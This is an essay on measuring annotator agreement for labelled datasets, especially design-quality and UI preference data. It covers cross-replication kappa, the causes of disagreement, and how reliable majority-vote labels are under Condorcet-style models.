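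Wong and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring agreement, and they find it dangerous that famous datasets such as ImageNet never reported any. They propose judging a kappa against a second measurement on the same items. Another group labels the items again with one thing changed, such as the annotators or the guidelines, and the dataset's builder calculates how well members of one group agree with members of the other.

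Let there be $N$ items, with $R$ annotators per item in group $X$ and $S$ in group $Y$. The label that annotator $r$ of group $X$ gives item $i$ is $x_{ri}$, and $y_{si}$ is the same for group $Y$. For unordered labels, the cross-kappa is

$$\kappa_x = 1 - \frac{d_o}{d_e}, \qquad d_o = \frac{1}{NRS}\sum_{i}\sum_{r}\sum_{s}[x_{ri} \neq y_{si}], \qquad d_e = \frac{1}{N^2RS}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{r}\sum_{s}[x_{ri} \neq y_{sj}]$$

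The square bracket is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match. So $d_o$ is how often people from different groups disagree about the same item, and $d_e$ is how often they would disagree if their labels came from randomly chosen items. With one annotator in each group, the formula gives Cohen's kappa.

Cross-kappa alone is hard to interpret, because a group whose members disagree among themselves can't agree well with anyone else. Even a perfect replication of a dataset with a kappa of 0.26 would have a cross-kappa of only 0.26. Wong and colleagues therefore divide by the geometric mean of the two groups' own kappas:

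$$\text{normalised } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x}{\sqrt{\kappa_X\,\kappa_Y}}$$

A normalised cross-kappa near 1 means that the groups differ from each other no more than their members differ among themselves. Suppose crowd workers tick 20% of the boxes for some flaw and designers tick 30%. If a crowd worker and a designer labelled randomly paired slides, they would differ on 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 38%, of boxes. If they differ on 28% of boxes for the same slide, cross-kappa is 1 − 0.28/0.38, or 0.26. With kappas of 0.26 among the crowd workers and 0.32 among the designers, the normalised value is about 0.9, so the crowd's labels are noisy but reflect the same judgments as the designers'. If they differ on 35% of boxes instead, the normalised value drops to about 0.3, which means the crowd is labelling something different from what the designers are.

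Wong and colleagues tried the method on nearly four million judgements of facial expressions. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur watched videos on the same platform and marked which of 30 emotions they saw. No video had more than two raters per city. These four results show how differently the same kappa can turn out:

| Emotion | Cities compared | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
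|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Contemplation | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.05 and 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

On the Landis and Koch scale, agreement on awe is "slight" and agreement on contentment is "moderate" in one city and "substantial" in the other. But the awe labels carry over between cities much better than the contentment labels do. Raters in Mexico City agreed fairly well with each other about which faces looked content, as did raters in Kuala Lumpur, but the two groups chose different faces. We can't tell from the numbers whether they saw the faces differently or understood the word "contentment" differently. A dataset builder who recruited in only one city would have seen a respectable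 kappa for contentment and had no reason to suspect a problem.

The normalised value for shame between Mexico City and Budapest is 2.15, although a value above 1 makes no sense because two groups can at best be identical. Mexico City's own kappa for shame was only 0.02, and dividing by a number so close to zero magnifies any chance error. Until there are confidence intervals for these measures, which Wong and colleagues list as future work, a normalised value based on very low kappas is weak evidence of how well two groups agree.

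For crowd datasets, they suggest having trusted annotators, such as medical experts or the researchers themselves, label a random part of the items, with at least two people per item. A crowd kappa far above the experts' could mean that workers copied each other or that the guidelines oversimplified the task. A crowd kappa far below the experts' could mean vague guidelines, unequal skill or a more varied group. SlideAudit would be a good candidate. If a few designers labelled 200 of its slides, we would know whether its crowd workers see roughly what designers see, which we can't determine from its kappa of 0.26.

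Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, used cross-replication to compare people with three small open language models on hate speech. Pairs of human annotators had average kappas of 0.50 to 0.78, depending on the dataset. The best model reached only about 0.30 to 0.34 against the human majority, and the other two were close to zero. Piot and colleagues found that the models still diverged from people under cross-replication, a more forgiving measure, so human disagreement was not the main reason for the poor match. The tested models were given no definition of hate speech, and much stronger models exist now.

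### What thresholds are good for

One objection to Wong and colleagues is that, without a threshold, a team can write poor guidelines, get a kappa of 0.2 and explain that the task is subjective. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, for example, detailed guidelines brought high agreement, but a team that stopped at the short definition might have concluded that people just don't agree about hate speech.

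*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of language models in annotation, takes the stricter view that researchers who rely on hand-labelled data must show that the labelling was reliable enough for their study's aims. It also treats low agreement as a diagnostic, since the pattern of disagreements can show which guidelines to repair. According to a handbook chapter from AgreeStat, many sciences separate acceptable from unacceptable results using quality standards that vary by field. James similarly regards agreement as an indicator that depends on context, not an absolute measure of quality.

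Reliability thresholds can also change how researchers use a dataset. Schmidt and colleagues had people grade answers from 0 to 4 and found an alpha of 0.571 for a single annotator's grade. This was below the level that Krippendorff considers reliable, so they kept the dataset but based their analyses on panel averages and majority verdicts rather than single grades. The panel averages had a reliability of 0.802.

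Replication does not fully replace such a standard. If two groups work from the same vague guidelines, both may have a kappa of 0.2 while the normalised cross-kappa is still close to 1, which would show that the vagueness is reproducible. Testing whether the guidelines are at fault requires giving the second group better ones. It therefore seems reasonable for researchers to choose a minimum kappa in advance for a stated use. A rating of "fair" on a general scale justifies very little, as does another dataset's low kappa.

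### How far designers agree

Zhang and colleagues cite UICrit's agreement figure of 0.29 as a precedent for SlideAudit's 0.26, arguing that design evaluation is a field "where subjectivity and interpretation are expected". *UICrit* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,059 critiques of 983 mobile app screens with the help of seven designers. Only one designer reviewed each screen, so the dataset itself has no agreement figure. The 0.29 comes from a later test in which six other design experts, with 5 to 30 years of experience, rated 60 critiques of six screens as valid, partially valid or invalid. Seventeen of these critiques came from UICrit's designers and 43 from Google's Gemini.

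SlideAudit's crowd workers had to find flaws themselves, while UICrit's experts graded existing critiques. To be valid, a critique had to be accurate and helpful, and the score also reflected whether it marked the right part of the screen. Two experts could agree that a button was too small but disagree about whether saying so was helpful. Fleiss' kappa also treats a split between "valid" and "partially valid" as full disagreement. The two low values therefore aren't evidence of one natural level of agreement in design.

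The same six experts also ranked three sets of critiques for each screen: one from designers, one from Gemini with examples from the dataset, and one from Gemini without examples. Their rankings had an agreement score of 0.55, but Duan and colleagues do not name the statistic, so it may not be on the same scale as the 0.29. Ranking was plausibly easier because the sets differed a lot in quality. The average critique scored 0.75 out of 1 for designers, 0.48 for Gemini with examples, and 0.31 for Gemini without them. Experts who disagree about many single critiques can still agree that one set is better, so a benchmark that only has to separate good sets from bad ones may not need high agreement on each critique.

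*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) offers stronger evidence about designers because all 20 participants, each with at least a year of professional experience, judged every item. The items were 600 pairs of app screens generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with both screens in a pair made from the same description. For each pair, the designers chose the better screen and rated it "better" or "much better", with no option for a tie.

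Two designers judging the same pair of screens chose the same one 62.4% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25. Rare labels can't explain the low alpha, since the designers chose the left and right screens about equally often and chance agreement was 50%. Agreement would be 62.4% if every pair of screens had split the 20 designers somewhere between 15 to 5 and 16 to 4. So a typical pair had a favourite, but a sizeable minority of professional designers preferred the other screen. When the strength of the preference also had to match, agreement was 38.6% and alpha was 0.10.

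Agreement varied by type of screen. It was highest for forms, at 72.1%, followed by lists, diallers and search screens at about 66% to 68%. Terms pages, cameras, media players and login screens had only about 54% to 57%. With chance at 50%, kappa was about 0.44 for forms and 0.08 to 0.14 for the lowest group. The 20 types averaged only 30 pairs each, so small differences between them are unreliable. Types with higher agreement also had more "much better" answers (a correlation of 0.77), so designers seem to agree more when one screen is clearly better. A dataset's overall kappa therefore depends partly on which screens its builders chose and how different the two screens in each pair were.

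Peng and colleagues then selected 106 pairs on which the designers had split 11 to 9 or closer and asked them for written reasons. Thirteen of the designers wrote 1,378 explanations, which GPT-5 sorted into themes. The two sides often noticed the same features but valued them differently. Some designers wanted a calm screen with few options, and others wanted more information in one view. Some found light, neutral colours trustworthy, and others found dark or saturated colours more premium. They also differed over whether large images added warmth or got in the way, and over whether a screen should have one obvious button or show more of the app's functions.

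Given these explanations, carelessness is unlikely to account for all the split pairs. The explanations are weaker evidence that each choice reflected a stable preference, because the designers saw their earlier answer before explaining it. A designer who had chosen almost at random could still look at the screen again and find something good to say about it.

#### Can a model learn one designer's taste?

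If designers have stable tastes, a model fitted to one designer should predict that designer's choices better than a model fitted to everyone. Peng and colleagues tested this with UIClip, a model that scores screenshots for design quality. They trained a separate version for each designer on 360 of that designer's choices and tested it on another 120. On average, the personal models predicted 60.2% of the choices correctly, while one model trained on all 20 designers' choices predicted 57.5%.

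The gain is modest, at about three more correct answers per designer, and it depended on using the strength of each preference in training. Personal models trained only on which screen won reached 57.2%, slightly below the pooled model, which did use strength. The difference was smaller for GPT-5, which predicted 58.9% of choices with eight examples from the designer in question, 57.6% with examples that combined everyone's answers, and 57.7% with no examples.

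Neither pooled baseline was a strict majority vote, although Peng and colleagues present these results as a problem for majority voting. They trained the pooled UIClip model on all the individual choices, including contradictory ones about the same pair. For GPT-5's examples, they averaged the designers' scores on a scale from −2 to 2 and rounded the result, choosing a winner at random if it was zero. One designer's "much better" could therefore outweigh another's "better", which can't happen in a majority vote.

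With 20 designers and 62.4% pairwise agreement, a strict majority vote must match between 64% and 77% of the individual choices in the whole dataset. Both kinds of model scored below this range. They were missing preferences that most designers shared as well as personal ones, so the small gain from personal training is weak evidence of how much of the disagreement is due to taste.

#### Changing the question

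Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* that agreement varied greatly with how designers gave their opinion. Twenty-one designers at Apple chose the better of two screens, wrote comments on a screen, drew annotations on it or edited it themselves. A language model turned the comments and annotations into an improved screen. Six researchers in human-computer interaction then chose the better screen from each pair without knowing where the screens came from.

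| What the designer did | How often the researchers made the same choice |
|---|---|
| Chose between two screens | 49.2% |
| Wrote comments | 57.3% |
| Drew annotations with comments | 63.6% |
| Edited the screen | 76.1% |

For the ranked pairs, agreement was no better than chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that giving designers more control reduces noise in the labels. That may be true, but the two tasks also used different kinds of pairs. In the ranking task, both screens came from a set that a program had already filtered to remove obviously bad designs. In the editing task, each pair consisted of an original screen and a professional's attempt to fix it. Recognising a repair is easier than choosing between two decent screens with different faults. The higher agreement on edited pairs is still useful to a builder who needs clear labels, but editing was slower. The designers ranked 4.8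 pairs a minute and took nearly three and a half minutes for each edit.

Which quality annotators judge also affects agreement outside design. In *SubjECTive-QA* (2024), three annotators labeled 2,747 answers that company executives gave in earnings calls. All three agreed on 72.6% of the answers when judging relevance, but on only 35.1% when judging assertiveness. The paper therefore treats relevance and clarity as more objective. The agreement rates alone don't show this, because most of the answers were labeled relevant and clear, and when one label dominates, all three annotators will often agree by chance.

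### Separating the causes of disagreement

*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) points out that an overall kappa or alpha does not show whether low agreement comes from errors, real subjectivity or incomplete guidelines. Dataset builders need to know the cause because the remedies conflict. Better guidelines help if the instructions were vague, but if designers have different tastes, strict guidelines make everyone apply the builder's taste. For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), interviewers asked researchers separately about annotators' errors, ambiguous items, items impossible to label, subjective items and labels whose acceptability depends on who the annotator is. For design and quality judgements, five causes of low agreement seem most important, and each has a test that could reveal it.

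| Cause | Test | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The same people label the same items again after a break | They often contradict themselves, with no pattern |
| Vague instructions | Annotators get clearer instructions and new training, then label fresh items | Agreement rises |
| Missing context | One of two similar groups gets more information about each item | That group agrees more |
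| Different thresholds | Annotators rate or rank the items instead of ticking a box | They order items similarly but tick at different rates |
| Different tastes | Repeat labelling, written reasons and replication with other groups | People repeat their own choices and defend them with conflicting priorities |

#### Repeat labelling

Repeat labelling is the most informative of these tests, because it separates lasting differences between people from variation within one person. As Landis and Koch note, kappa is closely analogous to an intraclass correlation, which measures what share of the variation in answers comes from the items. Suppose $\kappa_b$ is the kappa between different people and $\kappa_w$ is the kappa between one person's answers on two occasions. For yes-or-no questions, if the label frequencies stay the same and slips are independent, the variation in answers divides into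 three parts:

$$1 = \kappa_b + (\kappa_w - \kappa_b) + (1 - \kappa_w)$$

Here $\kappa_b$ reflects the judgment annotators share, $\kappa_w - \kappa_b$ reflects lasting personal differences, and $1 - \kappa_w$ reflects momentary variation, including slips, guesses and indecision.

In DesignPref, $\kappa_b$ is 0.25. If the designers judged all the pairs again and their self-agreement was 0.85, lasting differences would account for 0.60 of the variation and momentary changes for 0.15. If their self-agreement was 0.35, these shares would be 0.10 and 0.65, and most of the apparent differences in taste would be indecision. Peng and colleagues did not run this test, but they mention personal uncertainty as a possible further source of noise and noticed that designers sometimes changed their answer while deciding.

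Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, came close to such a test with 33 graduate students in computer science. The students judged pairs of chatbot answers to 720 prompts by rating each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, by choosing the better answer directly. They agreed with themselves only a little more than with each other. A student's ratings and direct choices gave the same preference 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. Between two different students, kappa was 0.38 for preferences taken from the ratings and 0.40 for direct choices.

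Carelessness is one possible reason, but the change of format is another. The answers that caused strong disagreement in one format had an overlap of only 0.25 with those that did in the other, where 1 is complete overlap. The same answers should have caused strong disagreement in both formats if they were just hard to judge. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the form of the task than on the individual items. A cleaner test would repeat the identical question after enough time for people to forget their answers.

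SlideAudit has no repeat labels, but Zhang and colleagues checked ten slides from each participant with an automated tool that flagged people who had ticked nothing, ticked everything or drawn incoherent boxes. This check catches obvious cheating but misses someone who glances at a slide and ticks a plausible flaw.

#### Instructions and context

Carelessness and vague instructions can both make people inconsistent. Retraining them with clearer instructions helps to tell the two causes apart, since it does little for someone who isn't reading the instructions. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, so their students could have been thinking of helpfulness, safety or accuracy. Agreement can also rise after retraining because the new instructions impose one side of a legitimate disagreement, for example by telling designers to prefer sparse screens, so a rise doesn't prove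 that the old instructions were wrong.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes a way to find which annotation guidelines need work. Annotators record which guideline applies to each item, and the researchers derive the label from that. This takes longer, but it can show when two people chose the same label using different guidelines, or disagreed because each had a different guideline in mind. For SlideAudit, a similar method could reveal whether annotators confuse "cluttered layout" with "excessive text density".

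Missing information can look like a difference of taste. A designer who finds a dark banking app "premium" and one who finds a light version "trustworthy" may be imagining different customers. If they agreed once the description named the customers, their disagreement would have been about context. Slides have the same problem, because a dense slide may be poor for a talk but good as a handout.

The multiple sclerosis data offers a partial test of whether context explains disagreement in medicine. Each neurologist had examined the patients in their own city but knew the others only from records. When they disagreed, the Winnipeg neurologist usually gave the more certain diagnosis for patients from both cities, including in 25 of the 36 disagreements about New Orleans patients. If the difference in context had been the main reason for their disagreements, the neurologist who was usually more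 certain should have changed with the city. The pattern was stronger for Winnipeg patients, so context may have played some part, but the neurologists probably also differed in how much evidence they needed before calling a case certain.

#### Thresholds and taste

Designers can have very different thresholds for calling one design "much better" than another. In DesignPref, one designer used that label for one pair out of 600, while another used it for 562. Their strength labels would differ greatly even if they had chosen the same winner every time. This helps explain why alpha was lower for strength (0.10) than for direction (0.25). *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) asked people directly for their cut-off for applying a label, and the answers had an alpha of 0.06. The paper does not treat this low agreement as a fault in the data, since there is no correct cut-off.

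Rankings and comparisons avoid the problem of thresholds because they only require people to put items in order. DesignPref's direction labels are comparisons, so different thresholds can't explain their alpha of 0.25. The remaining possible causes of disagreement are momentary variation, a vague idea of "better", missing context and taste. The written reasons are evidence that taste contributes. So is the small advantage of personal models, because they could not learn anything specific about a designer who chose at random. But without repeat labels, nobody can say how much of the disagreement comes from taste.

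Repeating the study with other designers would help show how widely the original group's tastes are shared. If designers from another country or branch of design disagreed among themselves just as often but had a normalised cross-kappa near 1 with the original group, both groups would probably have the same mix of tastes. A much lower value would suggest that the dataset had captured preferences particular to the original group. With only 20 designers, Peng and colleagues could not look for clusters with similar tastes, such as minimalists.

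### High agreement does not show validity

A label is valid if it measures what the builder wants to measure. Annotators can agree on an invalid label, for instance because they share a misconception or all follow the same poor shortcut in the guidelines. If SlideAudit's instructions had defined "too dense" as more than 40 words, annotators would have agreed almost perfectly, but their labels would have measured word count instead of how hard the slides were to read.

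*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the gap with language models as annotators. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using 12 versions of the task and running each version three times. The versions used the same definitions but differed in whether the model labelled the two categories together or separately, whether it received one tweet or six at once, and whether it had to state its confidence.

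When the researchers ran the same version of the task three times, the median Fleiss' kappa across runs was 0.91, or "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. The median Cohen's kappa was 0.76 between different versions of the task for the same model, and 0.54 between a model and the majority label from human annotators. Agreement followed this order for all seven models. Three runs of one model are therefore a poor substitute for three annotators, because they mostly repeat the same judgments, including any mistakes.

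The models' confidence scores did not reveal the problem either. They corresponded fairly well to how often a model would repeat its own label, but less well to how often a person would agree with it. Asking the models for confidence scores also raised the share of tweets they marked as offensive by 2.3 percentage points.

A kappa of 0.54 doesn't prove that the models were wrong whenever they differed from the human majority, because the majority is an imperfect standard for hate speech, and Reiter and colleagues don't treat it as the truth. But the models also contradicted each other, marking between 14.5% and 53.0% of the same tweets as hate speech, depending on the model and the version of the task. These setups can't all have been right, even though most gave nearly the same answers each time they were run.

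## How reliable is a majority label when annotators often disagree?

Kappa measures how well individual annotators agree with each other, but a benchmark scores models against the combined label of a panel. If annotators make independent mistakes, a majority vote cancels many of them, so a dataset with a low kappa can still have fairly good labels. Voting helps less, and can make the labels worse, when annotators share the same mistakes or when there is no right answer.

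### Condorcet's jury theorem and the equal-accuracy model

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when a vote beats a single judge. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance $p$ of choosing the correct answer, that $p$ is above 1/2, and that one voter's mistakes are independent of another's. Under these conditions, a larger panel is more likely to be right, and the chance of a correct majority approaches 100% as the panel grows. For an odd number of voters $n$, this chance is

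$$P_n = \sum_{m=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{m}\, p^m (1-p)^{n-m}$$

If three annotators are each independently right 75% of the time, all three are right in 42% of cases and exactly two are right in another 42%, so the majority is right 84% of the time.

Nobody can observe $p$ directly without knowing the correct answers, but the equal-accuracy model makes it possible to work it out from kappa. Two annotators match when both are right or both are wrong. If the two labels are equally common, chance agreement is 1/2, so

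$$\kappa = \frac{p^2 + (1-p)^2 - 1/2}{1/2} = (2p-1)^2$$

A kappa of 0.25 therefore implies that each annotator is right 75% of the time. The table shows the model's predictions for other values of kappa.

| Kappa | One annotator | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 7 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 66% | 73% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 84% | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| 0.40 | 82% | 91% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
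| 0.60 | 89% | 96% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Three annotators per item is a common choice regardless of kappa, but the reliability of the resulting labels differs greatly between the top and bottom rows. At a kappa of 0.25, about one label in six would be wrong. Using nine annotators would reduce this to one in twenty, at three times the cost per item. As *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* notes, a team with a fixed budget has to weigh extra labels against extra items. With 9,000 judgments, it could label 3,000 designs with 84% accuracy or 1,000 with 95%.

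The equation has a second solution, in which each annotator is right only 25% of the time. Kappa would still be 0.25, because people who make the same mistake agree with each other. A majority of nine would then be right just 5% of the time. Annotators are unlikely to be wrong about most of a dataset, but they could easily be wrong about some kinds of items, such as slides that break a rule on purpose.

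### Rare flaws

The table assumes that both labels are equally common and that annotators recognise each equally well. Neither is likely for design flaws. Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, gives a more general formula. Let $t$ be the share of items that truly have a flaw, $s$ the chance that an annotator ticks a real flaw, and $f$ the chance that an annotator ticks one that isn't there. The overall share of ticks is $r = ts + (1-t)f$, and

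$$\kappa = \frac{t(1-t)(s-f)^2}{r(1-r)}$$

In Kraemer's example, 5% of people have a condition, and a diagnosis is right for 95% of those who have it and 95% of those who don't. Kappa is 0.45, which would correspond to an accuracy of about 83% under the simpler formula. Voting is very useful here if the errors are independent. A single positive diagnosis is right half the time, while a positive diagnosis from at least two of three doctors is right 88% of the time.

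Quite different error rates could produce SlideAudit's published figures. The table below shows two hypothetical cases, which assume that all flaws and slides are alike. Both roughly match SlideAudit's kappa of 0.26 and its 7% of labels marked "present".

| | Readier annotators | More cautious annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes with a real flaw | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of ticking a real flaw | 60% | 40% |
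| Chance of ticking a flaw that isn't there | 6% | 2% |
| Kappa | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Majority labels that are "present" | 7.4% | 7.1% |
| Real flaws that the majority labels catch | 65% | 35% |
| "Present" labels that are correct | 87% | 99% |
| Chance that another panel of three confirms a "present" label | 57% | 35% |

With the cautious annotators, a majority vote catches only 35% of the real flaws, while a single annotator catches 40%. This happens because each annotator is more likely to miss a real flaw than to tick it, so Condorcet's condition fails whenever a flaw is present. Adding annotators would lower the majority's rate further. Scored against these labels, a model that reported every real flaw and nothing else would be marked wrong on 65% of its reports.

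SlideAudit told its annotators to tick only what they were confident about, so the cautious case is plausible. The strong-agreement flags in the released data could help show which case is closer, because all three annotators would have ticked 29% of the "present" labels if they were readier to tick and 18% if they were cautious.

### Would a second panel give the same labels?

Accuracy only makes sense if there is a true label, but for any dataset we can ask how well one panel's labels would match those of another panel of the same size. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) call this k-rater reliability, or aggregate reliability, and define it as the chance-corrected agreement between two sets of combined ratings. The calculation is the same as for single annotators, except that a panel's combined rating replaces each person's rating. Wong and Paritosh object that researchers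 switched to combined ratings but kept reporting the reliability of individual ones, which understates how reproducible their data is.

When the combined rating is an average, the Spearman-Brown formula from 1910 predicts its reliability $R_k$ from the reliability $R_1$ of a single rating:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,R_1}{1 + (k-1)\,R_1}$$

Wong and Paritosh tested this on WordSim-353, a dataset in which 13 people rated the similarity of 353 word pairs from 1 to 10. Researchers who use it as a benchmark use only the mean of the 13 ratings. In the original data, reliability was 0.59 for a single rating and 0.95 for the mean of 13, as the formula predicts.

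For a more direct test, they twice collected 13 new ratings per pair from online workers. Krippendorff's alpha between the two replications was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for means of 13. The formula's predictions also closely followed the observed values with only two ratings per pair as input.

The gain is smaller for panels of three, even panels of professionals. For *AUV-BENCH*, a benchmark of web page design, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) had three professional designers rate each of 1,395 pages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The designers had at least three years of industry experience and first studied 40 example pages, one for each score on each quality. Deng and colleagues recruited 51 designers and removed seven who had given every page the same extreme score.

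| Quality | Alpha for single ratings | Reliability of the mean of three |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.328 | 0.596 |
| Copy quality (the page's text) | 0.334 | 0.610 |
| Match between images and text | 0.402 | 0.667 |
| Layout | 0.431 | 0.694 |
| Average of all eight | 0.368 | 0.637 |

About eight designers would need to rate each page for the average copy-quality score to reach a reliability of 0.8 under the Spearman-Brown formula, and about 18 for it to reach 0.9. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two pages therefore means little when only three designers rated each. But these averages can still be used to compare models over hundreds of pages, where much of the random error cancels out.

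#### Why the formula does not cover majority votes

*Large sample variance of kappa in the case of different sets* (Fleiss, Nee and Landis, 1979) showed that with many items, kappa is practically identical to the reliability coefficient used in the Spearman-Brown formula. The formula therefore also works for yes-or-no labels if a panel's combined answer is the share of annotators who said yes. For SlideAudit, a kappa of 0.26 gives this share a reliability of about 0.51.

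A majority label records which answer got the most votes, but not its share of the votes. Wong and Paritosh knew of no coefficient for the reliability of such labels and said one would be particularly useful. None seems to have become standard since. Kraemer (1992) had already asked, in *How many raters?*, whether a consensus diagnosis could improve on unreliable yes-or-no diagnoses in medicine.

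Kappa alone doesn't show how reliable a majority label is, because reliability can differ between datasets with the same kappa. Suppose every design in one dataset splits the population 75 to 25, while in another, everyone agrees on a quarter of the designs and the population splits 50 to 50 on the rest. If both labels are equally common, kappa is 0.25 in both datasets. In the first dataset, the kappa between the majority labels of two panels is 0.47 for panels of three and 0.81 for panels of nine. In the second, it stays at 0.25 however large the panels are, because the majority label is random for three quarters of the designs.

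A builder with three votes per item couldn't tell these datasets apart, because in both, 44% of items would get unanimous votes and 56% would get two-to-one votes. Five votes per item would begin to separate them, since three-to-two votes would occur on 35% of the designs with 75-to-25 splits and on 47% of those in the mixed dataset. The surest method is to apply Wong and Paritosh's definition directly, by having a second panel label some of the items and calculating kappa between the two sets of majority labels. If a dataset already has many annotators per item, as DesignPref does with its 20 designers, the builder can divide them into separate panels without collecting new labels.

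Reducing a judgment to yes or no also lowers reliability. Kraemer shows that if a measurement with a reliability of 0.70 is split into "high" and "low", the kappa of the resulting labels is at most 0.494. By the same calculation, the reliability of AUV-Bench's average ratings for copy quality would have fallen from 0.61 to about 0.42 if Deng and colleagues had labelled the upper half of pages "good" and the lower half "bad". This estimate assumes that the ratings follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true of a five-point scale, but the loss would be large in any case.

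### When annotators make the same mistakes

Annotators who don't see each other's answers can still make the same mistakes. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) attributes this to common causes, including shared evidence, concepts or methods, and conditions such as noise. Three annotators who judge a slide from the same screenshot lack the same information about its audience. Designers who trained at similar schools may have learned to prefer empty space. The 40 examples in AUV-Bench could have a similar effect, since one designer prepared them and everyone studied them. If that designer had an unusual idea of good typography, the examples would have raised agreement by spreading that idea.

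Suppose annotators are right 85% of the time on four fifths of the slides. On the remaining fifth, they are right only 35% of the time because they share a preference for sparse slides. Overall, each annotator is right 75% of the time. If both labels are equally common on both kinds of slide, kappa is 0.41. The table compares the label accuracy we would infer from this kappa under the equal-accuracy model with the actual label accuracy.

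| Annotators per slide | Accuracy inferred from kappa | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 75% |
| 3 | 91% | 81% |
| 5 | 96% | 83% |
| 9 | 99% | 83% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

The shared preference raises kappa, because annotators who are misled in the same way agree with each other, and it also stops extra votes from helping. Accuracy starts to fall beyond seven annotators, because larger panels are more likely to get the misleading slides wrong. With an unlimited panel, accuracy equals the share of slides on which most annotators favor the correct label. Accuracy inferred from agreement is therefore best treated as an upper bound when annotators have a lot in common. RAND's *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement* (1989), which sets out methods for this kind of inference, likewise treats the results as direct estimates or upper bounds, depending on how the raters reach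 their judgments.

A more varied panel can make majority labels more reliable, even if its kappa is lower. If some annotators had learned to value dense, informative slides, they would make mistakes on different items from the other annotators, and a majority vote could cancel more of those mistakes. The dataset builder would see less agreement and might wrongly conclude that the labels had got worse.

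Annotators also differ in skill. If one is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time, so the best annotator would do better alone. Statistical models of annotator skill try to solve this by giving some votes more weight. But a dataset builder who knows only that the three annotators disagree can't tell which one to trust.

### When there is no correct answer

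In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann say the main metaphysical assumption behind these theorems is that one alternative is objectively correct. This assumption is reasonable for some design questions, such as whether one element covers another. But there may be no correct answer to which of two app screens looks better.

The same formula still works, but $p$ is now the share of a population who prefer the more popular screen, and $P_n$ is the chance that a randomly chosen panel of $n$ people chooses that screen. If 55% of designers prefer screen A, a panel of three chooses A 57% of the time and a panel of nine does so 62% of the time. Two separate panels of three would choose the same screen only 51% of the time. A panel would need about 270 designers to choose A with 95% probability.

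If a benchmark includes many such pairs, like those in DesignPref that split its designers almost evenly, a model's score depends partly on which designers happened to be on the panel. A panel of 270 would reliably show that A is slightly more popular, but the benchmark would still mark a model wrong for choosing B, which 45% of designers prefer.

A minority view is also less likely to win the vote in a larger panel. If 30% of a population prefer a dense layout, that preference wins in 22% of panels of three but only 10% of panels of nine. If the same people are in the minority on item after item, the final labels hardly represent them. Prabhakaran, Davani and Diaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, looked for this pattern by comparing individual annotators' labels with the majority labels on the items they had annotated. For joy, most annotators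 agreed with the majority label at about the same rate. For sentiment (how positive or negative a text is), about a third of annotators, more than 450 people, had very low agreement with it. Some of them may have been careless or misunderstood the task, but the majority label in that dataset clearly can't be described as the view of a typical annotator.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* warns that a model can match majority labels better than it matches individual annotators without being more accurate. The study found the same effect with the roles reversed, as the majority vote of several language models agreed better with individual people than single models did.

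### Ties and missing majorities

A vote on a yes-or-no question can tie only when the number of annotators is even. If four annotators are each independently right 75% of the time, they split two to two on 21% of items. When a coin toss decides these ties, the labels are right 84% of the time, the same as with three annotators. The fourth vote does help show which items were close.

Adding a fifth annotator only for tied items is a better use of the money. This produces the same labels as a majority of five on every item, because a fifth vote can't overturn a three-to-one lead. Accuracy rises to 90% with an average of 4.2 votes per item. Similarly, two annotators and a tie-breaker match the accuracy of three annotators on every item, with an average of 2.4 votes. The tie-breaker should not know how the others voted or that the item is disputed. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of votes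 for every item, so it should be calculated from the votes collected before any tie-breaking.

If a flaw counts as "present" only when more than half the annotators tick it, a tie means "absent". Adding a fourth annotator to a three-person SlideAudit panel under the same rule would make flaws harder to record, because the threshold would rise from two ticks out of three to three out of four.

With more than two labels, there may be no majority even with an odd number of annotators. Suppose there are five labels, annotators are right 60% of the time, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other four labels. Three annotators would then choose three different labels on 24% of items. One option is to record that there was no consensus. The *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) labels the emotion in such recordings "None", which users could misread as "no emotion".

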